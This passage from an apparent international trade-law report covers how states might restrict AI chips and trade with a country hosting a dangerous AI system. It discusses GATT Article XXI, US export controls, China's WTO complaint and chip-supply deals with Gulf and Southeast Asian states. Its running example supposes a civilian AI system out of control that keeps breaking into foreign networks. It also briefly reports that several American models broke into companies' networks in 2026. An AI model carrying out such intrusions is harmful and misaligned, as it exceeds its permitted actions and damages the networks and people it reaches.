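Paragraph (c) would give the responding state a much simpler defence. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists and order states to interrupt their economic relations with another state. If it ordered an embargo on AI chips for the host state, every WTO member that complied would be carrying out a Charter obligation. A panel would not have to decide whether relations had broken down, and even the host's close allies could take part.

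This defence covers only what a state is obliged to do. An order to stop supplying chips would not justify a tariff on the host's textiles, and a resolution that only encouraged states to act would not be enough. Such a resolution could still support a defence under paragraph (b) if the Council found that the AI system threatened international peace. In the Russian case the panel gave weight to General Assembly resolutions, and a finding by the Council would be at least as persuasive.

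Getting the Council to act would be difficult because the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, can each veto a resolution. Paragraph (c) is therefore more realistic to use against a smaller country that hosts a system than against either of them.

### Should each government decide for itself?

The United States says it has held since the GATT negotiations that each member judges its own security needs. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* for the Norwegian steel case argues from the text that the words "taken in time of" describe the action, and that the action is whatever the member considers necessary. On this reading, paragraph (b) is a single clause that the member applies for itself, including the part about emergencies.

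American officials also argue that security is a political question, and Pagán said the WTO is not competent to assess its members' foreign relations. They add that litigation is pointless because no government would give up a measure it thinks it needs for its security. In January 2023, according to *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024), the United States called it "a mistake to begin adjudicating national security at the WTO".

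The United States has proposed two versions of a remedy for countries affected by security measures. In a December 2024 paper, it argued that litigating disputes over such measures "undermines the foundations of the WTO" (Kanth 2024, *US seeks to terminate litigation of disputes involving security exceptions*). Under that paper's proposal, affected countries could still bring a non-violation claim, which is a complaint that a measure has upset the balance of trade benefits even if it broke no rule. The complaining country can seek compensation or withdraw benefits of its own, but the other side may keep its measure.

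The March 2026 proposal followed *On WTO Reform*, a December 2025 communication in which the United States put the exception on the reform agenda. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, another blog post, reproduces the proposal's text. Under the proposal, each member would decide both whether its action is necessary and whether an emergency exists, and a panel could only note that the member had invoked the exception. The post notes that the text does not make clear whether the Trump administration still accepts non-violation claims.

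The main argument against the American reading persuaded the 2019 panel. If each member could decide for itself whether there was an emergency, the drafters would have had no reason to list the situations in which it may act, and a member's GATT obligations would depend on its own will. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article that reviews disputes since 1949, argues that governments' practice does not support a wholly self-judging clause either. The panel was more cautious about that practice and found only that members had never agreed on what the article meant.

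The negotiating record of 1947 partly supports each side. The American negotiator assured Australia that the ordinary dispute procedures would apply to the security clause, and the 2019 panel counted this assurance against Russia. But the negotiator also said that nobody could accuse a member acting under the clause of violating the treaty, and that a country harmed by such action could seek "redress of some kind". This position is close to the American proposal of 2024.

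Negotiators have written broader security exceptions into some newer trade agreements. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets a party apply measures it considers necessary for its essential security, with no list of situations. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which covers 15 countries in Asia and the Pacific, keeps the GATT's list but adds national emergencies and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power, water and communications. This wording suits AI much better than the GATT's, because an attack on a power grid would qualify without any breakdown in relations between governments. It would not help a responding state defend a breach of the GATT itself.

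The panels have the better argument on the text, but the American concern about prevention is reasonable. Non-violation claims would be a sensible compromise for AI. They would let the responding state keep its tariff as long as it feared the AI system, and let the host recover some of the lost trade benefits. A right to invoke the exception without consequences would be easy to abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Soaring Abuse of National Security Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System* counts 30 American notices of technical regulations since 2017 that cite national security.

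The 2026 proposal would need a formal interpretation of the WTO agreements, which three-quarters of the members must approve. The European Union, Canada, Australia and Mexico welcomed or supported central parts of the 2019 ruling, so that majority looks unlikely.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

The United States can avoid the consequences of losing a case by appealing, without a new interpretation of the security exception. A losing member has no duty to comply with a panel's report until WTO members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless one of the parties appeals. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017, so an appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, can now postpone adoption indefinitely.

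Saudi Arabia appealed in this way in 2020. It later restored relations with Qatar, which ended the case in April 2022 without seeking adoption of the report. The United States appealed the ruling on China's steel complaint in the same way (Kobayashi, *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, 2024), and it also appealed the Hong Kong ruling. Members have adopted only the report in the Russian case, which Russia won, so none of the rulings has forced a government to withdraw a measure.

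The United States openly used this route at a meeting on 24 February 2026. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth 2026) reports that the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the seven vacancies on the Appellate Body, this time backed by 130 countries. At the same meeting, it appealed to the empty body against a ruling in China's favour on tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidises clean energy. The appeal stops that ruling from taking effect, and a similar appeal would do the same to a ruling against a tariff aimed at an AI system.

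A responding state that lost on Article XXI would thus mainly suffer some damage to its reputation and pay legal fees. But it should expect a final decision if it and the host both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, a group including the European Union and China whose members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body.

The host state could also retaliate without waiting for WTO authorization. China did so after the American steel tariffs, and a panel later found its tariffs unlawful too, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. But the host could also block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The outcome would then depend less on Article XXI than on which economy could bear the lost trade for longer.

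## China's WTO complaint against US chip controls

Lawyers often give export controls as an example of retorsion, which needs no justification, because a state is normally free to decide what it sells abroad. WTO members have less freedom, because the GATT limits bans on exports as well as taxes on imports. The host and the responding state are both members, so Measure 2, refusing licences for new shipments of AI chips, may need a justification. China has relied on the GATT limits since December 2022 to challenge American controls on advanced chips. The WTO has never ruled on the complaint, so the law has to be inferred from older cases and the treaty's drafting history.

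### How the American controls work

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule to stop China from buying or making the most advanced chips. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), describes its provisions. BIS said it was worried that China would use such chips, and AI run on them, for military planning, autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons design and surveillance of its own citizens.

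The rule added high-end chips, computers containing them and some chip-making machines to the Commerce Control List, the list of items that may need a licence. A company has to apply to BIS to send any of these to China, and BIS usually starts from a presumption of refusal. The seller also needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips or technology will end up in a Chinese supercomputer or chip factory.

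The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a security concern, and nobody may send them items covered by US export rules without a licence. These items can include ordinary goods that appear on no control list.

The United States made about 12 percent of the world's chips in 2022 and none of the most advanced ones, so these controls would have achieved little if they had applied only to goods leaving the country. BIS therefore extended them to some foreign-made goods through its foreign direct product rules. If a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip on American machines for a company in Shanghai, and those machines are themselves the product of listed American technology, the chip falls under American rules and the seller needs a licence from Washington. A stricter version applied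 to 28 Chinese firms on the Entity List. BIS also barred American citizens and companies from helping to develop or produce certain chips in China without a licence, and many American engineers and executives there soon left their jobs or moved to other posts.

Chinese imports of chip-making equipment were down 40 percent in November 2022. BIS tightened the rules a year later. According to its own summary, it kept the licence requirement for all of China, changed the thresholds for which chips count as advanced, and added measures against evasion. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and to more foreign-made goods, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

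### What China claims

China opened WTO dispute DS615 on 12 December 2022 by requesting consultations, the first stage of a dispute. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of the case so far.

China's two most important claims rest on Articles I and XI of the GATT. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give the same advantage to like goods bound for every member. This duty, called most-favoured-nation treatment, also covers export rules and formalities. China says the United States breaches it by requiring licences for exports to China that it does not require for exports to other members. Article XI forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to another member by any means except duties, taxes and other charges, and China says the controls are such a restriction.

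China also invokes the WTO's agreements on investment measures, services and intellectual property, partly because the controls reach technology and people as well as goods. It also claims that the United States told certain chip companies to apply for licences before publishing the rule, although Article X of the GATT requires prompt publication.

China's wider accusation is that the security argument is a pretext. Its request, published in Spanish as the WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), puts the American control list at about 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international agreements on weapons and sensitive goods. The American export control statute makes it national policy to keep the country's leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The request also quotes American officials. Three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake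 Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

China revised the complaint in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and again in January 2025, after the December 2024 rule. In the last addition, China strengthened its claim under Article I by pointing out that the newer rules applied a presumption of approval to some exports to other countries and required licences for companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

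The United States agreed to consultations but repeated its usual position that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. It said so even in the letter, published by USTR, that let Taiwan join the consultations. It refused Russia's request to join because of the invasion of Ukraine and because it did not think Russia had a real trade interest in the case.

China became entitled to request a panel in early 2023 but had not done so by the time Jaffe's article appeared in 2026, more than three years after its first request for consultations. One likely reason is that the United States could appeal any ruling to the empty Appellate Body, as the National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* noted within days of the filing. China may also be reluctant to win, because a ruling that security controls on exports need strict proof would apply to its own controls on minerals and technology.

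### Why an export ban looks like a breach

Article XI covers restrictions "made effective through" export licences or other measures, and earlier panels read those words broadly. In 1988 a GATT panel found that delays in Japan's licensing of chip exports, which held up some shipments for up to three months, were in themselves a restriction. In 1999 a WTO panel held that India's import licences broke Article XI, which governs both imports and exports, because officials had discretion to refuse them. If delays alone are a restriction, a policy of normally refusing licences must be one too.

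China can challenge the rule itself without identifying a Chinese company that lost an order, because the GATT protects the conditions of competition as well as particular sales.

Jaffe still calls the question open, and some arguments support the American side. The drafters wanted countries to replace quotas with tariffs, so "export licences" may mean only the licences that governments use to share out a quota. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's controls on rare earths, they used Article XI against the quotas, but to challenge limits on which companies could export, they relied on separate promises China made when it joined the WTO. Governments have also coordinated security controls on exports since the late 1940s, almost without complaint.

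WTO reporting practice, however, suggests that Article XI covers at least some security controls. Since 2012, members have had to notify all their quantitative restrictions and name the WTO provision that justifies each one. The WTO's guide lists the security exception in Article XXI among the possible justifications, which would be unnecessary if Article XI did not cover security controls at all. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) cites a WTO report in which members justified 108 notified restrictions, or 15 percent, under Article XXI. Jaffe knows of no American notification of the chip controls.

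China has the better argument on Article XI. The American reading depends on a purpose that the text does not mention, and governments' long silence about security controls could just as easily reflect reluctance to litigate them. Recent panels have usually decided whether there was a breach before turning to the exception, so the United States could not count on avoiding the question. The result is still close because the exception may excuse the breach.

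### Two earlier complaints

Czechoslovakia brought the first case of this kind in 1949, a year after its Communist Party took power. The United States required licences for exports to Europe and refused many for the Soviet bloc. Czechoslovakia called this discrimination. It also objected to the American idea of withholding goods because they added to a country's "war potential", since almost anything an industrial economy uses might do that.

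The American delegate answered that officials looked at each application separately. In one case a buyer wanted ball bearings for farm machinery, but experts judged from their size, type and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military uses. He declined to name the goods the US government thought most strategic, because the security exception lets a government keep such information secret.

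The member governments rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one. Cuba's delegate said the security exception overrode Article I, so the question about that article did not need an answer. The chairman took the same approach and refused Czechoslovakia's request for a decision on whether the controls conformed to Article I. Article XI did not come up because Czechoslovakia had relied on a neighbouring article about discrimination in quotas.

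The United States can cite the vote as early support for security controls, but it is a weak precedent. Diplomats decided the case early in the Cold War and gave no legal reasons. When Russia cited the vote in the transit case seventy years later, the panel reviewed Russia's measures anyway. The ball bearings case also differs from the present controls, because in 1949 the United States defended its system by saying that it investigated each shipment, whereas in 2022 it presumed refusal for a whole country.

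The second complaint, by South Korea against Japan, ended without a decision. In 2019, during a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korea's chip industry needed. Exporters could no longer use one bulk licence for many shipments to South Korea, though they still could for other countries. South Korea invoked both Article I and Article XI, so it evidently thought Article XI covered more than quota licences. Japan's trade minister said the controls were consistent with WTO rules. The United States said that, to the extent Japan had acted for security reasons, the dispute did not belong at the WTO, according to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*.

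South Korea withdrew the case in March 2023. By then the controls had changed trade. Jaffe cites a study by the economists Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang, which found that the controls sharply cut trade in the affected chemicals between the two countries, while both traded more with the United States.

### Goods for a military establishment

The United States would have to show something close to a breakdown in relations with China to defend the chip controls under the clause on emergencies, and it has lost every case in which a panel examined whether such a breakdown existed. Jaffe thinks it would do better under Article XXI(b)(ii), which covers action relating to trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", and to trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

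This clause does not require an emergency. The panel in the Hong Kong labelling case remarked that it concerns a type of trade, not the gravity of a situation, and Svetlicinii and Su conclude that a government can use it in peacetime. But no panel has ever applied it.

Most AI chips are not implements of war. In *Chip Security*, Kim calls semiconductors paradigmatic dual-use goods, with both commercial and military uses. A chip built to a military specification might count as an implement of war, but chips used in commercial data centres would have to qualify as other goods supplied to a military. That raises the question of whose purpose counts and how a government can know it.

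The drafters discussed this in 1947. Australia wanted to be able to restrict exports for its long-term defence plans, and the American and Canadian delegates objected that this could cover almost anything. The Australian delegate then asked about iron ore that would go to ordinary smelters first and a foreign army later. The American delegate replied that the clause would apply if the exporting country was satisfied that the purpose was to supply a military "immediately or ultimately". A government can therefore refuse chips to a civilian distributor that is buying for an army.

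Svetlicinii and Su draw from this history what they call a purpose test. The government must show that the trade is meant to supply a military, not just that a military could use the goods, and that it had grounds to believe this when it imposed the restriction. They would apply the test in two stages. Evidence of a possible military use is enough to put a product on a control list, but to refuse a licence, officials need reason to think that the particular shipment is likely to reach a military. American drafters took the same view in their internal discussions, describing the clause as covering specific shipments of specific goods. Other governments did not see those discussions, so a panel might give them little weight.

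The United States has good evidence that some chip shipments reach the Chinese military. Chinese policy encourages private companies to supply the armed forces directly, and Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban. Jaffe thinks this makes the defence plausible even for commercial chips. If military buyers purchase through civilian ones, a government can argue that it cannot tell safe orders from dangerous ones and must control them all.

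A presumption of refusal for an entire economy is harder to defend. The rule also covers chips for Chinese hospitals, game studios and online shops, most of which are clearly not bought for the military. Sullivan's remark about keeping the largest possible lead sounds more like the long-term planning that the drafters rejected. The concern about surveillance falls outside the clause too, unless the military is doing the surveillance.

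The outcome would depend largely on how strictly a panel checked the evidence. Svetlicinii and Su fear that, because a government can keep its intelligence secret, a panel would settle for proof that the chips could have a military use, which would make the purpose test very easy to meet. A panel might also accept refusals to companies with military ties but reject the presumption against everyone else, much as the panel in the Saudi case accepted one measure and rejected another.

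### Chips refused after a civilian AI accident

In the running example, a private company runs the AI system and never meant it to break into foreign networks. If the responding state refuses chips because of the break-ins, Article XXI(b)(ii) does not apply, since the chips would supply a company's data centre and the danger comes from what the system does there, not from any army. Svetlicinii and Su say that AI's cybersecurity risks fall outside the clause unless a military uses the technology.

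The answer would change with the buyer, as these invented cases show.

| Buyer in the host state | Does Article XXI(b)(ii) cover a refusal? |
|---|---|
| The army's own computing centre | Yes |
| A cloud company that rents part of its capacity to the army | Probably, for the chips that serve the army |
| The company whose AI system keeps breaking into networks, with no military customers | No |
| A university whose computers the army might take over in a war | Probably not |

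The cloud company could give the responding state an argument. The wording does not require the security interest to be military, as long as the trade supplies a military. A government worried about intrusions might therefore refuse chips to a company that runs the dangerous system and also works for the host's army. The argument is untested, and a panel would probably ask whether the government knew about the army contract when it refused the licence or found out afterwards.

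The responding state could also invoke Article XX, the GATT's list of general exceptions. Paragraph (b) allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, so it could apply if the intrusions shut down hospitals or power grids. It is hard to see how it would apply to break-ins that steal data from a ministry. Under Article XX, the panel decides what is necessary. It would ask how much refusing new chips reduces the danger when the system already runs on old ones, and whether a milder measure would work. The responding state would also have to treat other countries with similarly dangerous systems the same way.

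This leaves a gap in the treaty, whose drafters in 1947 could hardly have foreseen a civilian AI system out of control. A government can refuse to export chips in peacetime because a foreign army wants them. It can refuse them because a civilian system is out of control only if there is an emergency in international relations or if it can show that a chip ban would reduce a threat to life.

### China's own controls

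China now uses export controls too, the same kind of measure it is complaining about. The day after the United States issued its December 2024 rule, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. It suspended some of these controls in November 2025.

China controls some AI technology too. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added speech recognition and personalised recommendation to the technologies that need an export licence. It passed a general Export Control Law later that year. In 2023 it restricted exports of some high-performance civilian drones. As Svetlicinii and Su note, the commerce ministry cited the risk that buyers would convert them to military use, which is close to the American argument about chips.

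Article XI applies to China's export controls on drones and metals just as it does to the American chip controls, so it is harder for China to argue that the American controls are an abuse. China's controls also suggest that both leading AI powers want to stay free to decide who gets their technology, and that neither has much to gain from a precise ruling on when they may refuse.

### Measure 2: refusing licences for AI chips

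If the host belongs to the WTO, refusing the licences is not retorsion unless an exception applies. It restricts exports, contrary to Article XI, and treats the host worse than other members, contrary to Article I. The clause on military supplies does not help in the example, because the buyers are civilian. The clause on emergencies might help if relations with the host had collapsed, or if a panel preferred the looser definition from the Russian case. A WTO panel would not consider a countermeasures defence. The refusal is therefore probably unlawful while the two governments are still on ordinary terms.

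The responding state could strengthen its case by looking for military customers before it decides and recording what it finds for each refusal. It could also refuse chips only to the company that runs the system and the data centres that serve it. That would still be a restriction under Article XI, but it would be easier to defend under either exception and would reduce the trade loss for which the host could eventually retaliate. Article XI permits export taxes, but the state could not use one to target the host, because Article I requires the same rate for every member and the tax would also apply to sales to friendly buyers.

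In practice the legal risk is as modest as it is for the tariff in Measure 4, and no GATT or WTO panel has ever ruled against a security control on exports. A responding state that makes essential chips may well decide to refuse export licences and argue about Article XXI later, as the United States has done, but it should not assume that its right to do so is beyond challenge.

If the host is outside the WTO, as Iran, Belarus and Algeria are, refusing to sell it chips is correctly labelled retorsion, whatever the reason. The responding state owes it nothing under the GATT, though a trade agreement or an old friendship treaty may promise access. The host may still buy chips through a trader in a neighbouring country, and that country may be a WTO member with full rights under Articles I and XI. A licence that lets the neighbour buy chips but forbids it to pass them on restricts its trade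 far less than a ban, though officials would have to check where the chips end up.

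## US chip licences and supply agreements with countries that host data centres

A country that makes AI chips can promise them to another country, refuse them, or withdraw an earlier promise. In July 2026 the United States let chosen buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import AI chips without a licence. In November it began to require licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, none of which is under an American arms embargo. Measure 5, withdrawing a chip-supply commitment, depends on how far such promises are legally binding and how much a host state loses when they end.

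### The rule of 16 November 2026

The November rule closes a gap in the older controls. BIS, the US export control agency, advised in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import the best American chips could therefore rent them in a data centre in another country.

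The first main control in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. This group is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

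Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, a small number for a company training advanced models. BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites.

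The second control requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of the five named countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS exempts buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Press accounts differed on the rule's scope. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, said the restricted data centres were in the embargoed countries. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", including one in Norway that rents enough chips to a Chinese company. Johnson also described the 90-day transition as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licences, but it applies to data centres that were already serving the restricted companies.

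### Ninety days and a duty to know the customer

The rule took effect on 19 November. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". BIS threatens to restrict future shipments because it has no practical way to remove the chips the operator already has. A separate 30-day provision protects some shipments already on their way.

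Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. BIS calls this "due diligence". It is a duty of companies under American law, separate from a state's due diligence duty under international law to prevent harm to other states.

The checks have to continue after the sale. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local banks and rents them to a Chinese AI company two years later, it needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster say this applies even if whoever has the chips by then took no part in the original purchase. On paper, the United States can therefore regulate how a foreign company uses a chip long after the sale.

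### A rule about diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule by the risk of chips and computing power being diverted, not the risk of losing control of an AI system. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is now the American government's term for AI.) In the rule itself, BIS worries that companies from embargoed countries could train models that help armies and intelligence services with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

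A company's nationality therefore matters more than the safety of its systems. A careful local owner of a data centre in Singapore needs a licence for its chips, while an American AI company with a data centre there does not, even if its models have broken into other companies' networks, as several American models did in 2026.

The timing also had little to do with AI accidents. Days earlier, the press had reported on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI and found server racks with the AI chips missing.

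In the rule, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. The department would be penalising a government for failing to stop private companies, much as the responding state does in the running example.

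The United States would have a weaker legal position than in that example. No general rule of international law obliges Malaysia to enforce American export controls, so tolerating evasion of them is not by itself an internationally wrongful act and cannot justify a countermeasure. The United States could lower a country's status as retorsion if it had never promised the country that status. Import restrictions and new licence requirements against a WTO member would raise the same GATT problems as Measures 4 and 2.

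### How governments in Southeast Asia reacted

Singapore responded on the day BIS filed the rule. A spokesperson quoted by Ang said the government did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent other countries' laws. The government asked Washington for details and consulted the affected firms. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said Thailand was prepared and would examine data centres more closely because it did not want to become a hub for sending chips on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment.

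Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the US rules. He also wanted Washington to clarify the licence requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements.

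By 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had accepted the US chip export rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar can't exempt those investors from an American licence requirement, but he can refuse to help enforce it.

Malaysia also lacked the information to enforce the rule. Johari asked the United States for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, so that Malaysia could stop the chips from being sent on to other countries (AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). He told parliament that the authorities did not have proper records of chip customers (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). A state responding to a dangerous AI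 system should expect the same difficulty, because the host government may not know which data centre runs the system. Until someone tells the host government, it is hard to call its failure to act a refusal.

These mostly cooperative responses are weak evidence of how a host would react to a demand to shut down its own AI system, because the United States was asking the four governments to stop a trade they said they did not want, and they could hope for more chips in return.

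### Chips for the Gulf states

The United States made its most generous promise to the UAE. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a framework for AI cooperation and plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. The press reported at the time that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres and to protect the technology from diversion.

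BIS wrote much of this into a US regulation in July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American AI companies can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Everyone else there still needs one, including state-owned corporations that BIS has not approved. BIS also "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

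The regulation leaves the United States a good deal of control. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. Approved buyers also remain subject to BIS's rules on end uses and end users, including the November control on data centres. Even an approved Emirati data centre would therefore need a licence for new chips if it planned to serve a large Chinese customer.

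Nothing in the regulation suggests that the United States owes the UAE this access under international law. BIS presents it as a change to its own rules that recognises the UAE's export controls and its military and commercial ties with the United States. BIS adopted the change without public notice and comment, as American law allows for export controls, and put it into effect on 10 July, four days before formal publication. BIS could probably reverse it just as quickly. The underlying framework also looks like a political promise rather than a binding commitment, although the word "framework" does not settle the question.

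Saudi Arabia got a more limited arrangement. In November 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with the United States, a form governments usually choose when they do not want to be legally bound. The Commerce Department then allowed Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions, and approved the same number for G42, an Emirati company. These were export authorisations, and US regulations let BIS revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's general exemption, so the United States can also reduce supplies by approving fewer applications.

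### Pax Silica and the trade agreement with Malaysia

In the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, the United States and several partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, said they would work together on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The UAE joined in January 2026. The declaration sets out shared aims but does not promise any country a number of chips, and a signatory can stop taking part without having to terminate an agreement. Singapore signed, but the United States still added it to the licence list eleven months later.

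The United States and Malaysia signed a trade agreement in October 2025 in the form of a treaty, with obligations, procedures for entry into force and a right to terminate on written notice. Malaysia agreed, among other things, to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. But the agreement was to take effect only after both sides confirmed that they had completed their domestic procedures. Its future became uncertain in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to negotiate.

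If the agreement were in force, letting companies evade the November rule could breach Malaysia's promise to the United States, which might be able to respond with a countermeasure. A treaty in which a country agreed to stop AI systems on its territory from breaking into foreign networks would have the same effect, because the responding state could rely on a written promise instead of the uncertain duty of due diligence.

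Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004. The agreement's security exception lets each side take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and does not limit them to a list of situations as the GATT does. The United States could therefore defend the chip licences more easily under that agreement than at the WTO.

### When a promise is binding

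Whether a chip-supply commitment is binding depends on what the two governments intended, judged by the text and the circumstances rather than the title. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their border dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to sign a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were binding anyway, because they recorded commitments both governments had accepted.

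A government can also bind itself by making a promise, without any agreement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep its public promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although nobody had given anything in return. The promise must be clear and the speaker must intend to be bound, so a president's remark at a summit that a country will "get plenty of chips" would not be enough. A signed text with quantities, delivery dates and an arbitration clause would very probably bind the government.

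If the commitment is only political, leaving it breaks no obligation and is therefore retorsion, though other countries may trust the responding state's next promise less. If the commitment is binding, the responding state needs an exit clause, a security exception or, failing those, a countermeasure. Even with an exit clause, it must keep supplying chips during any notice period. A treaty with no termination clause can be particularly hard to leave. Under the general law of treaties, a party can usually withdraw from one only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only on twelve months' notice.

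Private contracts can complicate the withdrawal. If a data centre company has already paid for chips, the seller may owe it a refund, depending on what the contract says about a refused licence. If the host's investors put money into the responding state in return for the promised chips, they might also try to sue under the investment treaty. They would have to show that the chips were connected to that investment, which would be difficult if the chips were meant for a data centre in the host state.

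### Who controls the supply

Refusing to supply AI chips can hurt a host state because so few companies make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A host state might find another designer, but it could not replace all three companies within a few years.

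A country that controls chip design can't necessarily stop production elsewhere, but the United States does so by applying its rules to foreign goods made with American technology. Under those rules, a foreign factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule makes that harder to show for chips from some foreign designers, so a designer in a restricted country can't easily order its own AI chips from TSMC.

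Other responding states have less power. The host would notice within weeks if Taiwan stopped shipping finished chips, but if the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, the host would lose only the chips from any factories it was still building. Either government would also risk a great deal by acting against the United States as host, because the Dutch company ASML needs light sources made in San Diego for its machines and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. The host could also retaliate in other ways, as China did over the chipmaker Nexperia.

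### What stricter controls would do to China

China is the hardest test of chip denial because it is a large economy with its own chip industry. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, under two American policies.

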